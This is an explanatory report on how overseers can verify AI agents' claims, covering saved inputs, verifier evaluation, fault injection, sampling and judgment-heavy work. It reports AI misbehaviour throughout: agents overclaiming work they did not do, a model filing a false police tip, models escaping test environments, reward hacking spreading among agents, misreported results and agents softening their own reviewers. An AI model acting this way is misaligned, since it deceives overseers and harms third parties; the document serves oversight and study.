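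The perfect score is partly due to the design, because Liu chose faults that break the rules the program enforces. The tests with individual checks removed are more informative. The program accepted all 36 endings with an altered value when it didn't repeat the calculation, and all 36 incomplete endings when it didn't check for missing answers.

In a second experiment, agents could keep working after a refusal. When they started from unfinished work, they stopped with an unsupported answer in none of 66 runs under the stricter rule, compared with 40 of 66 under the existing software. The stricter rule didn't reduce how often agents finished with a supported answer, which they did in 97 of 132 runs across all starting points, compared with 92 under the existing software. It added an average of 0.9 turns and about a quarter of a cent per run. All the data were invented and the agents used a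 single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results could differ with real data or other models.

A certificate shows that an answer follows from the recorded trace, not that the trace is true. If the supplier had typed 86.00 for coffee instead of 8.60, the program would certify a rise of 77.20. It would also accept a false ledger if the entries were consistent, and it can't detect that the contract omits something the owner needed. It can only compute things such as sums, differences and rankings, so it can't check whether a customer's reply is a complaint.

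### "No other prices changed"

Suppose the owner now asks the agent for every change in the corrected list, which has the same 120 products as the first. The agent reports that coffee, green tea and cocoa have new prices and that no other prices changed.

Three rows from each list are enough to check the claim about coffee, green tea and cocoa. Confirming the claim that no other prices changed requires the rows for all 117 remaining products from both lists.

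The saved tool results show that the agent received all 120 rows of the first list but only 100 rows of the corrected one, because the file reader cut off the rest. OverclaimBench would still count the corrected list as touched. But the agent covered only 100/120 of that list, or 0.83, and had no basis for a claim about the last 20 products.

The harness had saved both complete lists on arrival, so the owner can settle the claim without the agent. A program matches the rows by product number, then lists every price that differs and every product that appears in only one list. It finds four changes:

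| Product | Row | Price on 1 November | Price on 3 November | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 8.80 | 8.60 | Changed |
| Green tea | 17 | 5.50 | 5.40 | Changed |
| Cocoa | 31 | 4.40 | 4.50 | Changed |
| Honey | 112 | 7.20 | 7.90 | No change |

The honey row contradicts the agent's claim. If honey had stayed at 7.20, the claim would have been true only by luck, because the agent never saw that row. A report that it had compared all 120 rows would have been false either way. An owner who only needs the right prices can rely on the program's comparison, but one deciding whether to give the agent longer documents should also check which rows the agent read.

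The agent could have avoided the error by running such a program itself. *Read Less, Solve More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much of a source a program processes from how much of it the model sees. A program can compare all 120 rows and show the model only the four changes and the row count, so the owner shouldn't fault the agent for receiving few lines. The owner should ask for the program, the hashes of both lists and the number of rows compared, and have the harness run the program again. Someone should also read the program, because it might skip a price written as "7,90" without reporting an error.

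Even a correct comparison covers only the supplier's two lists. Making the same claim about the shop's own database would require snapshots of the product table.

### Storage, privacy and sources that change

Text takes up little space. The largest set of files in OverclaimBench, the proofs, came to about 381,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is probably one or two megabytes. The total can grow quickly if the harness saves every request in full, because each request usually repeats much of the earlier conversation. The harness can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and listing the hashes of the pieces in each request. Zhu and Chang measured their detailed records of simulated trades at 9.9 kilobytes per trade.

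Privacy is a bigger problem, as it is with snapshots, because saved customer replies are a second copy of everything those customers wrote. Zhu and Chang encrypt private evidence so that only an auditor can open it, and they fix the list of expected trades beforehand. In a test on 30 trades, they withheld all the private evidence, and the verifier could still confirm that no trade was missing but couldn't check the claims about how much buyers and sellers had gained. The verifier could no longer confirm that the set was complete when they withheld the final record of one trade.

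The shop's owner can separate the evidence in the same way. A list of keyed hashes would let someone confirm, without reading the replies, that the agent received all 100, but checking the agent's summary requires the text. The owner also has to decide who may open the text and when to delete it. Any recomputation should be finished before the text is deleted, because nobody can repeat the work from hashes alone.

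A saved input shows what a source contained when the agent read it, but the source may have changed since. The system in *Read Less, Solve More* discards evidence when the source's hash changes, just as test results expire when code changes. Under that rule, the corrected price list would void any result that depended on the first one. Hashing a whole web page may be too strict, because a new advertisement would change the hash, so the owner could hash only the table of prices.

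The harness has to save a web page when the agent receives it, because a later visit may return a newer version and some sites show different prices to different visitors. If the owner orders honey a week later, the saved price list can show whether the agent reported the old price correctly, but the harness should fetch the current list before the owner pays.

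## Testing the checks and deciding how much to demand

A saved input or a snapshot is useful only if the verifier that reads it reaches the right verdict. An overseer can test this by giving the verifier work that contains known errors, to see how many false reports it would accept and how much good work it would reject. The overseer needs both figures to decide which actions are worth checking.

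### How Sauron reaches a verdict

Sanayei and colleagues call their verifier for personal-assistant jobs Sauron. In one job, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replied only that it had updated the report. Sauron had 30 requirements to check, using a trace of 51 events and the final state. It works in six steps:

1. A small language model groups requirements that probably need the same evidence and writes a short guide to the job. The guide suggests where to look but can't count as evidence.
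2. For each group, a second model, the investigator, searches the trace and the final state with read-only tools. Each search returns a limited amount of text, so the investigator doesn't have to read everything.
3. The investigator writes each finding as (x, t, ℓ), where x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is the location of the source. One claim was that the savings goal was $20,000. Its type was a stored value, and its location was the goal's entry in the budget.
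4. A separate component fetches the material from that location. A program compares exact values. For claims that need interpretation, a model sees only the claim and the cited material, so that the investigator's reasoning doesn't influence it.
5. If the claim fails, the component sends it back with a reason, and the investigator can revise it. A claim that the agent had emailed the report failed because the component couldn't retrieve the cited source.
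6. The investigator proposes a verdict of "met" or "unmet" on each requirement. A final component accepts the verdict only if confirmed claims support it, then saves a receipt that lists those claims and their sources.

One requirement was that the report's total for Amazon purchases match the account data. The report gave $1,147, but the trace showed that the agent had retrieved $1,832.48. Those two confirmed claims supported a verdict of "unmet".

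This kind of receipt comes from the verifier, unlike the mail service's receipts for the shop's emails. It lets an overseer look up the evidence behind a verdict without repeating the search.

When a group has eight or more requirements, Sauron uses another model call for requirements about every item in a set, to assess whether the confirmed claims cover the whole set.

### What each kind of evidence added

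Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four other verifiers on the 2,586 requirements from 100 jobs. Two people had labeled each requirement as met or unmet, and a senior annotator had settled their disagreements. About 30 percent were unmet.

The researchers scored each verifier by F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the verifier's "unmet" verdicts that were correct. Recall (R) is the share of the truly unmet requirements that it found. Then

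F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A verifier that marked everything "unmet" would have perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 would be low. The table gives the results when all five verifiers used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Every verifier could also read the agent's final response.

| Verifier | Other evidence | F1, all requirements | F1, process | F1, outcome | Cost for 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
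| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |
| Archipelago | State, from snapshots | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 | $235 |
| Sauron | State and trace | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |

Autorubric found 83 percent of the unmet requirements, but only 53 percent of its "unmet" verdicts were right. It accepted 131 requirements that the agent hadn't met and rejected 557 that the agent had met. An overseer who relied on it would send back a lot of good work.

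The verifiers differ in more than their access to evidence. Agent-as-a-Judge scored lowest even though it could inspect both the state and the trace. To isolate the trace's effect, Sanayei and colleagues removed Sauron's access to it and changed nothing else, and F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81. That drop probably overstates how much the trace helps on ordinary jobs, because 354 of the 860 test cases came from a set of deliberately altered runs, many of which could be judged only from the trace.

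Access to evidence also mattered more than the strength of the model. Sauron scored 0.91 with the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, at a total cost of $7.80, while Autorubric scored no higher than 0.70 with any of the eight models the researchers tried. An overseer with a small budget should therefore give the verifier better evidence before paying for a stronger model.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron still disagreed with the human labels 65 times, and all but three of these disagreements were about what a requirement meant. For example, one requirement gave a billing date of May 22, 2026, and the agent reported the date without the year. The human graders accepted this, but Sauron didn't. The owner can prevent some of these disagreements by stating how exact an answer must be.

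### Injecting faults into good work

Researchers can measure how well a verifier detects particular errors through fault injection, altering a record so that it contains a known fault. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty run and one clean control. They used 13 kinds of fault, such as a missing tool call, a report of an action that never happened, and a stored value that had disappeared after a tool reported saving it.

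Sauron judged 97 percent of the faulty runs correctly and 2 percent of the controls incorrectly. Without the trace, Gandalf judged 52 percent of the faulty runs correctly and 43 percent of the controls incorrectly. When the researchers gave it the full trace, those figures improved to 74 and 7 percent.

The trace alone didn't help detect values that had disappeared, because it showed only that a tool had reported saving them. Finding that they were missing required checking the state. Even with the full trace, Gandalf and Autorubric objected to the clean controls more often than to the faulty runs. Sauron and Archipelago made no errors on this kind of fault.

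An overseer can test any evidence requirement in the same way:

1. Choose a finished job whose result someone has confirmed by hand.
2. Copy its records, and change one thing in the copy so that a particular claim becomes false or impossible to settle.
3. Write down the right verdict.
4. Run the check on both the original and the altered copy.
5. Repeat with other jobs and other faults.

For the shop, the tests might include these:

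| Check | Change to the copy | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of price snapshots | Put one product back to its old price | Contradicted |
| Comparison of price snapshots | Delete one product from the later snapshot | Undecidable |
| Comparison of price snapshots | Change only a row's last-update time | Supported |
| Matching of the 340 emails | Replace one recipient with a stranger, so that the total stays at 340 | Contradicted |
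| Fresh look at the admin switch | Turn the switch off on a test site after the agent's last screenshot | Contradicted |

The third test detects false alarms. A check that rejects every altered file would pass most of the other tests but would be useless.

### What the test figures mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent reports on 1,000 actions, and 50 of the reports are false. If a verifier performs as well as Sauron did on the altered runs, the expected results are:

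| Verdict | 50 false reports | 950 true reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 48 or 49 | 19 |
| Accepted | 1 or 2 | 931 |

The overseer has 67 or 68 rejections to look into, and about 72 percent of them are real errors. If only five of the 1,000 reports were false, the verifier would probably catch all five but would also raise about 20 false alarms. Only one rejection in five would then be a real error, although the likelihood ratio of a rejection would still be about 48. An overseer whose agent rarely misreports should therefore recheck the evidence before telling the agent to redo the work.

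These figures are probably optimistic, because injected faults can be easier to find than real ones. Each altered run came with one requirement aimed at the fault, so the verifier had a specific error to look for. Sanayei and colleagues also left out cases in which the evidence was ambiguous. A real mistake may be one that no requirement mentions, or it may affect several later steps that all seem consistent with one another.

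Sauron scored much lower on TRAIL, a collection of 148 traces with real errors that people had labeled. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its F1 for identifying the kinds of error present was 0.53 on general-assistant tasks and 0.68 on software repairs. It found 73 percent of the error locations in the first group and 43 percent in the second. TRAIL is also a harder test because it has 21 categories of error and provides no final state, so the lower scores can't be attributed entirely to the errors being real.

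The researchers also did not test Sauron against an agent trained to deceive it. They warn that text an agent writes to sway the verifier could mislead the parts that rely on a model. An overseer should add real errors to the test set as they are discovered, including those the check missed.

### When a check is worth its cost

The owner can decide whether to check an action by comparing the loss that the check should prevent with what it costs. A check is worthwhile if

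p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × a

Here p is the chance that the report is false, d is the share of false reports the check catches, and L is the loss that catching a false report would prevent. The check costs c and raises a false alarm on a fraction f of true reports. Resolving each false alarm costs a.

Sauron cost about $0.21 per run in the fault test. Suppose 5 percent of the agent's reports are false and each false alarm costs $5 of the owner's time. With the catch and false-alarm rates from that test, the right side comes to about $0.31, and the check is worthwhile if L exceeds about $6.30. If only 0.5 percent of reports were false, L would have to exceed about $64.

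Reversibility affects L, the loss the owner can still prevent. If the owner finds a wrong price within a minute, L is close to the full loss the price would have caused. If the owner finds a wrong email after the agent has sent it, L may be little more than the value of a prompt apology. A check can therefore be worth much more before an action than after it.

The formula works best for small losses that happen often. An average is a poor guide when one error could close the shop, because the shop wouldn't stay open long enough for savings on other days to make up the loss. For actions with that risk, the owner should plan for a bad outcome and accept a check that looks too expensive on average.

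The owner should estimate the rate of false reports from their own checks, separately for each kind of action. Published rates vary too much to use instead, from about 6 percent of Advani's customer-service runs to 37 percent of the coding reports that Yang and colleagues sampled.

### Evidence before an action and evidence after it

Evidence collected before an action can show that the agent has permission, is about to act on the right thing, and can undo the action if necessary. Only evidence collected afterwards can show whether the action worked, and by then it is too late to prevent the action's effects.

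For the shop, the owner might divide the requirements like this:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Required before | Required after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the pricing script | Easy to undo until the script runs on live prices | A saved commit | A diff and a fresh test run |
| Change the prices | The owner can restore prices, but some customers may have paid the wrong amount | A snapshot stored out of the agent's reach | A comparison of every row |
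| Turn on the new prices | The owner can turn them off again | A completed price comparison | The admin setting and public page in a fresh session |
| Email 340 customers | Nobody can recall the emails | Approval of the exact text and list | The mail service's own records |
| Pay the supplier | The money may not come back | Approval of the account and amount | The bank's record |
| Sort customer replies | A complaint may wait a few days | A saved copy of the replies | A random sample read by a person |

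The owner could save time by checking the script and the prices together afterwards, but should keep changing the prices separate from turning them on. If the agent can't turn on the new prices until the price comparison passes, a wrong price does much less harm.

Anthropic uses both kinds of check in its own tests of models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors read transcripts after the tests. They found that models had exploited errors in how Anthropic set up some test environments, though without compromising any outside system. Blocking suits actions that a program can recognize at once, while later review can find problems that become clear only over many steps.

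### How large a random sample to check

When each action can do only a little harm and checking one takes a person's time, the owner can check a random sample. If a fraction p of the reports is false and the owner checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each randomly chosen report has a probability of 1 − p of being true, so all n are true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.05, a sample of 59 gives 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 0.95. The number rises quickly as false reports become rarer:

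| Share of reports that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers assume that the pool of reports is large and that the check recognizes every false report. If the check catches only 97 percent of false reports, the owner needs 61 checks at p = 0.05 instead of 59. The owner should also choose the sample after the agent has reported, so that the agent can't take more care over the reports that someone will read.

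An owner who finds one false report among the sorted replies knows there is a problem but not where the other errors are. If the owner finds none in 59, an error rate above 5 percent is unlikely, but a 5 percent rate would still mean 50 errors in 1,000 reports.

The same formula applies to fault tests. Sanayei and colleagues used 49 pairs for each kind of fault. A verifier that misses 6 percent of one kind would still catch all 49 about one time in 20. So a perfect score on a handful of injected faults is weak evidence that the check will catch nearly all faults of that kind.

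Sampling is a bad way to control rare, severe errors. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments and sends one of them, a large one, to the wrong account. A random sample of 59 has a 5.9 percent chance of including that payment, and even then the money has already been sent. The owner should sort actions by how much harm they could do, check all those that could do severe harm before they happen, and sample from the rest.

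### Records that nobody reads in time

An overseer can collect excellent evidence and still miss an error because nobody looks at the evidence. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a false tip that it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page didn't describe the killer.

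According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, among other things, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A harness that blocked form submissions on live websites would have stopped the tip from reaching the police.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. Those dates come from bdnews24's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

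The police therefore had a record from the receiving system, which is usually the best evidence of an outside action, and Anthropic could later quote the model's message. Neither fact protected anyone during the 72 days, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, but in Philadelphia the impact was minimal because of a spam filter. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

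A search of saved records can also miss the ones that matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company believed models might have had internet access. The scan found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems. However, an AI agent that helped find the transcripts had overlooked one set. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and it contained a fourth case, from January.

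Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. A simple first stage makes it possible to cover a huge collection, but any case it misses never reaches the second stage, so it needs fault injection as much as Claude's review does.

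To avoid a backlog, the shop's owner can decide before the job who will read each record, by when, and what they will do if it contradicts the report. For the emails, the owner might compare the mail service's list with the approved list by 19:00 and stop all further mailings if the two differ. The owner can test the arrangement by adding an invented error to a copy of the evening's records and timing how long someone takes to respond. A record that nobody would act on may not be worth the storage or the privacy risk.

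### When agents copy work that passed a bad check

Accepting a false result can do more harm when other agents can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

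In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. A program labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" if it didn't. These results are all for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
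| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences are good evidence that the "accepted" label made agents more likely to cheat, because Vaid also showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. But the label can't explain all of the cheating, because a third of the agents cheated after the AI reviewer had judged the cheat, even though the reviewer approved it in only one of 172 cases. Agents who saw the cheat also saw a working way to pass a test that honest code always failed.

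Telling agents the acceptance rule was enough to start the cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. Orzechowski and colleagues had found that telling agents exactly what a program would check helped them finish file transfers. Their program checked for the result the user wanted, whereas Vaid's visible tests contained an error.

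Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30 percent of agents were cheating when the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12 percent when they posted warnings.

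Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

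Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

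They do give an overseer of several agents a reason to demand more evidence before accepting anything. The loss from one wrong acceptance includes whatever the other agents copy from it, and a sample size based on last month's rate of false reports may be too small if cheating has spread since. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings from honest agents reach the team before then.

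If several agents shared the shop's pricing work, the owner could let each agent's code into the shared record only after it passed the hidden tests. Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected cheat stops other agents from copying it, so the owner should still check each agent's work separately.

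## Work with no known right answer

Ground truth is an independently known right answer that someone can score work against. The shop's price update has one, because the supplier's list and the owner's instruction determine the correct price of every product. Nobody has such an answer for which products the shop should drop. Many research conclusions, business strategies and designs also lack ground truth, as does any assessment of whether a new AI system is safe to release. Sometimes the answer becomes known later, as when a forecast comes due, but sometimes it never does. For example, once the shop has dropped a tea, nobody can observe what its customers would have done if the tea had stayed.

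An overseer can't demand proof that work with no known right answer is correct. But most of the claims in it are usually ordinary ones that the overseer can settle by checking records, and separating these out shows how much of the work depends on judgment.

### Splitting a report into kinds of claim

Suppose a company asks an agent whether its new customer-service chatbot is safe to release. The agent runs 500 test conversations and writes a report containing 40 claims. In this invented example, they divide as follows:

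| Kind of claim | Number | Example | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | 22 | "I ran 500 test conversations with version 3 of the chatbot" | The trace, the hash of the version tested and the saved conversations |
| Results that someone can recompute | 10 | "The chatbot revealed private data in 1.4 percent of conversations" | The labeled conversations and the program that counted them |
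| Judgments | 8 | "These conversations resemble what customers will ask" | The reasons, the evidence on both sides and what would change the conclusion |

The 1.4 percent is seven conversations out of 500. A program can quickly repeat that count, but someone first had to decide what to treat as private data. The overseer should ask for the rule the agent used, because a result that looks purely numerical may depend on a judgment that isn't in the report.

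Records can settle 32 of the 40 claims, but all 32 could be true and the chatbot could still be unsafe if the test conversations were nothing like real ones. The 32 claims are still worth checking because one false claim can undermine the whole conclusion, for example if the agent had actually tested version 2.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a real case from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress and tests models on tasks from its own work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The trace would show the limit, and anyone could recompute the 22 percent. Only the interpretation was wrong, and a reader who saw the limit next to the finding would have had a good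 chance of noticing the error.

An overseer can also check whether the evidence cited for a judgment supports it. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, had an agent do this for 2,335 claims from three public collections of fact-checks, climate claims and scientific claims. For each claim, the agent read a packet of evidence and recorded whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, failed to establish it or was mixed. Claims not marked "supports" went back to their authors. The agent couldn't see the labels that other people had already given the claims.

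The agent chose the right relation for 67.6 percent of the claims. Answering "supports" every time would have been right for 38.5 percent. The agent sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that needed attention, along with 295 of the 900 that didn't. About one in five of the claims it passed as supported were unsupported. A verdict of "supports" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5.8, which is useful but far from proof.

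The agent did worst on mixed evidence, where it was right in only 44 of 192 cases. That is a serious weakness for difficult judgments, where the evidence usually points both ways. The scores may also overstate the agent's ability, because its model could have been trained on these public collections.

### The advice to drop a tea

At the end of the price update, the shop's agent recommended dropping some products. Suppose one was an oolong tea. The agent's reasons divide in the same way:

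| Claim | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I read last year's sales records for all 400 products" | What the agent did | The rows that its tools returned |
| "The oolong earned 62.00 before storage and waste" | Recomputable | Sales of 31 bags at a profit of 2.00 each |
| "Storage and waste cost 150.00" | Recomputable | The shop's accounts |
| "Its nine buyers brought in 720.00 of profit on other products" | Recomputable | The nine customers' orders |
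| "Those customers will keep shopping here" | Judgment | The agent's reasons, and whatever the owner knows about the customers |

Dropping the tea would save 88.00 a year (150 − 62). The shop would be worse off if it lost more than about 12 percent (88/720) of the profit from those nine customers' other purchases. If each customer accounts for 80.00 of that profit, the shop can afford to lose one but not two.

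The owner still doesn't know whether the advice is right, but the question has narrowed from "Should the shop drop this tea?" to "Will two of these nine people leave?" The owner may know some of them and could ask them. When the owner can't ask, several methods can partly substitute for a known answer.

### Repeating the work from the same inputs

An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can give the same raw inputs to several agents that can't see one another's work. If the agents reach different conclusions, either at least one of them has made a mistake or the answer depends on choices that the inputs don't settle.

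Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents run 4,946 analyses. Each agent received one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and decided for itself how to clean and analyze the data. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and judged 3,303 of them (67 percent) valid. The valid analyses still disagreed with one another. For example, when testing whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely, some found a positive effect and others a negative one.

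The agents' instructions also affected the results. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The second group supported the hypothesis more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the second group's runs, but the instructions still shifted the results among the runs it passed.

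An agent could therefore run many analyses, report the most convenient one and pass an audit. The overseer should ask how many analyses the agent ran and see all the results. A form listing the main choices won't be enough. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that about a third of the 1,120 choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from their runs fell outside the categories they had prepared, and that one such choice changed a conclusion. The harness should save the code for every analysis.

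Human analysts disagree too. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared human and agent analyses of whether soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. The answer was yes in 76 percent of 29 analyses by human teams and in 86 percent of those by agents. Disagreement among agents therefore doesn't prove that their work was careless.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose five agents all recommend dropping the oolong, but the sales records don't mention that it was out of stock for five months. All five would make the same mistake because they read the same incomplete records. Running several agents on the same records can show where they handle the information differently, but not what the records leave out.

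Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

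A formula shows how much shared error reduces the value of extra opinions. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation r. Averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. Three such models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 1.3. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3, and three people at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

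*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running a data analysis many times and using models from at least two providers. Using multiple providers should help somewhat, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. It also found that more accurate models share more errors, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

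### Criteria, known cases and reworded questions

Before reading the agent's advice, the owner can write down what would justify dropping a product. For example, the product must have lost money for a year while in stock, and its buyers must spend little on anything else. Setting the criteria first prevents the agent or the owner from adjusting them to fit the answer. Advice that meets the criteria may still be wrong, because they may leave out something important, such as the newspaper reviews that a tea attracts.

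Criteria can also reward work that only looks good. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment in which Meta researchers replaced sections of published computer-science papers with sections written by a model. AI judges preferred the replacements to the experts' originals in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons. When the researchers gave a judge a standard grading rubric, it scored the model's section higher every time. They then developed rubrics that favored expert writing, but the evidence from people that this solved the problem came from 38 judgments, 18 of them by authors rating sections of their own papers.

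The overseer can test criteria on old work before relying on them. If the owner's criteria would have led to dropping a product that later became a best seller, they need changing.

The owner could also test the agent on old decisions by mixing in several products that the shop dropped in earlier years and giving the agent only the records that existed at the time. These cases test whether the agent's judgments turn out well, while planted defects test whether it read something and recognized an error. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two similar sources of cases for studying AIs that do research: finished research whose results appeared after the model's training data ended, and work that experts can judge reliably but the people supervising the agent can't.

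If an agent gets 20 cases with known answers right, its error rate is unlikely to be above about 14 percent, by the same arithmetic as for a random sample. But that holds only for cases like those 20. People often know the answer to a case because it was easy, so the agent may do worse on hard ones. The agent may also remember the answers rather than work them out. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found agents that repeated published findings from their training instead of analyzing the data.

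Rewording the question takes less work. The owner could ask one fresh session which products to drop and another which to keep. If the oolong appears on both lists, the owner has good reason to ignore the advice about it. The sessions must be separate, since an agent that can see its first answer may repeat it.

A stable answer can still be wrong, and the test detects only sensitivity to the specific wording tried. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly, while encouraging agents to look for support changed the conclusions a great deal. An overseer who tried only the plausibility wording would have judged the results fairly stable.

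The rewordings should include questions about possible faults. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, April 2026) describes asking an agent to build a set of questions that each needed several steps of reasoning. The questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent presented a neat sample and mentioned no problem. When asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw at once.

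### Critique, debate and AI judges

Critique goes further than rewording because it gives a second agent the job of finding faults. A specific objection is useful whoever makes it, since the overseer can check it. If a critic says the oolong was out of stock for five months, the owner can look at the stock records instead of trusting the critic.

A critic that finds nothing provides much weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that agreement between two models doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. The critic may also believe what the first agent wrote. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers gave a reasonable picture of straightforward work, but persuasive write-ups sometimes misled them, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. Agents that started their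 own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. An overseer should therefore write the critic's instructions and give the critic the raw records before it sees the agent's account.

In a debate, two AI agents argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. This is meant to spare the judge from evaluating the whole argument. If a false conclusion depends on at least one false step, the opposing agent can point to that step and the judge can examine only that. For the oolong, one agent might claim that none of the nine buyers orders anything else, and the other could cite an order that disproves it.

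Bowkis and colleagues identify two obstacles to using debate for difficult research. First, resolving the disputed step may require a judgment on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Second, debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, but many research conclusions rest on a body of uncertain evidence whose parts share assumptions, so no single step is decisive. Debate can also miss an error that both agents share, because neither will raise it.

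Using an AI judge creates another problem if it favors AI work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported how six recent models did on tasks that Epoch's employees normally do. Graders scored the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In October, the best models that Hong and colleagues tested had met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements on average. None of the six models in November met the full standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Models also preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had let the models do the grading, it could have concluded that they were ready to replace its staff.

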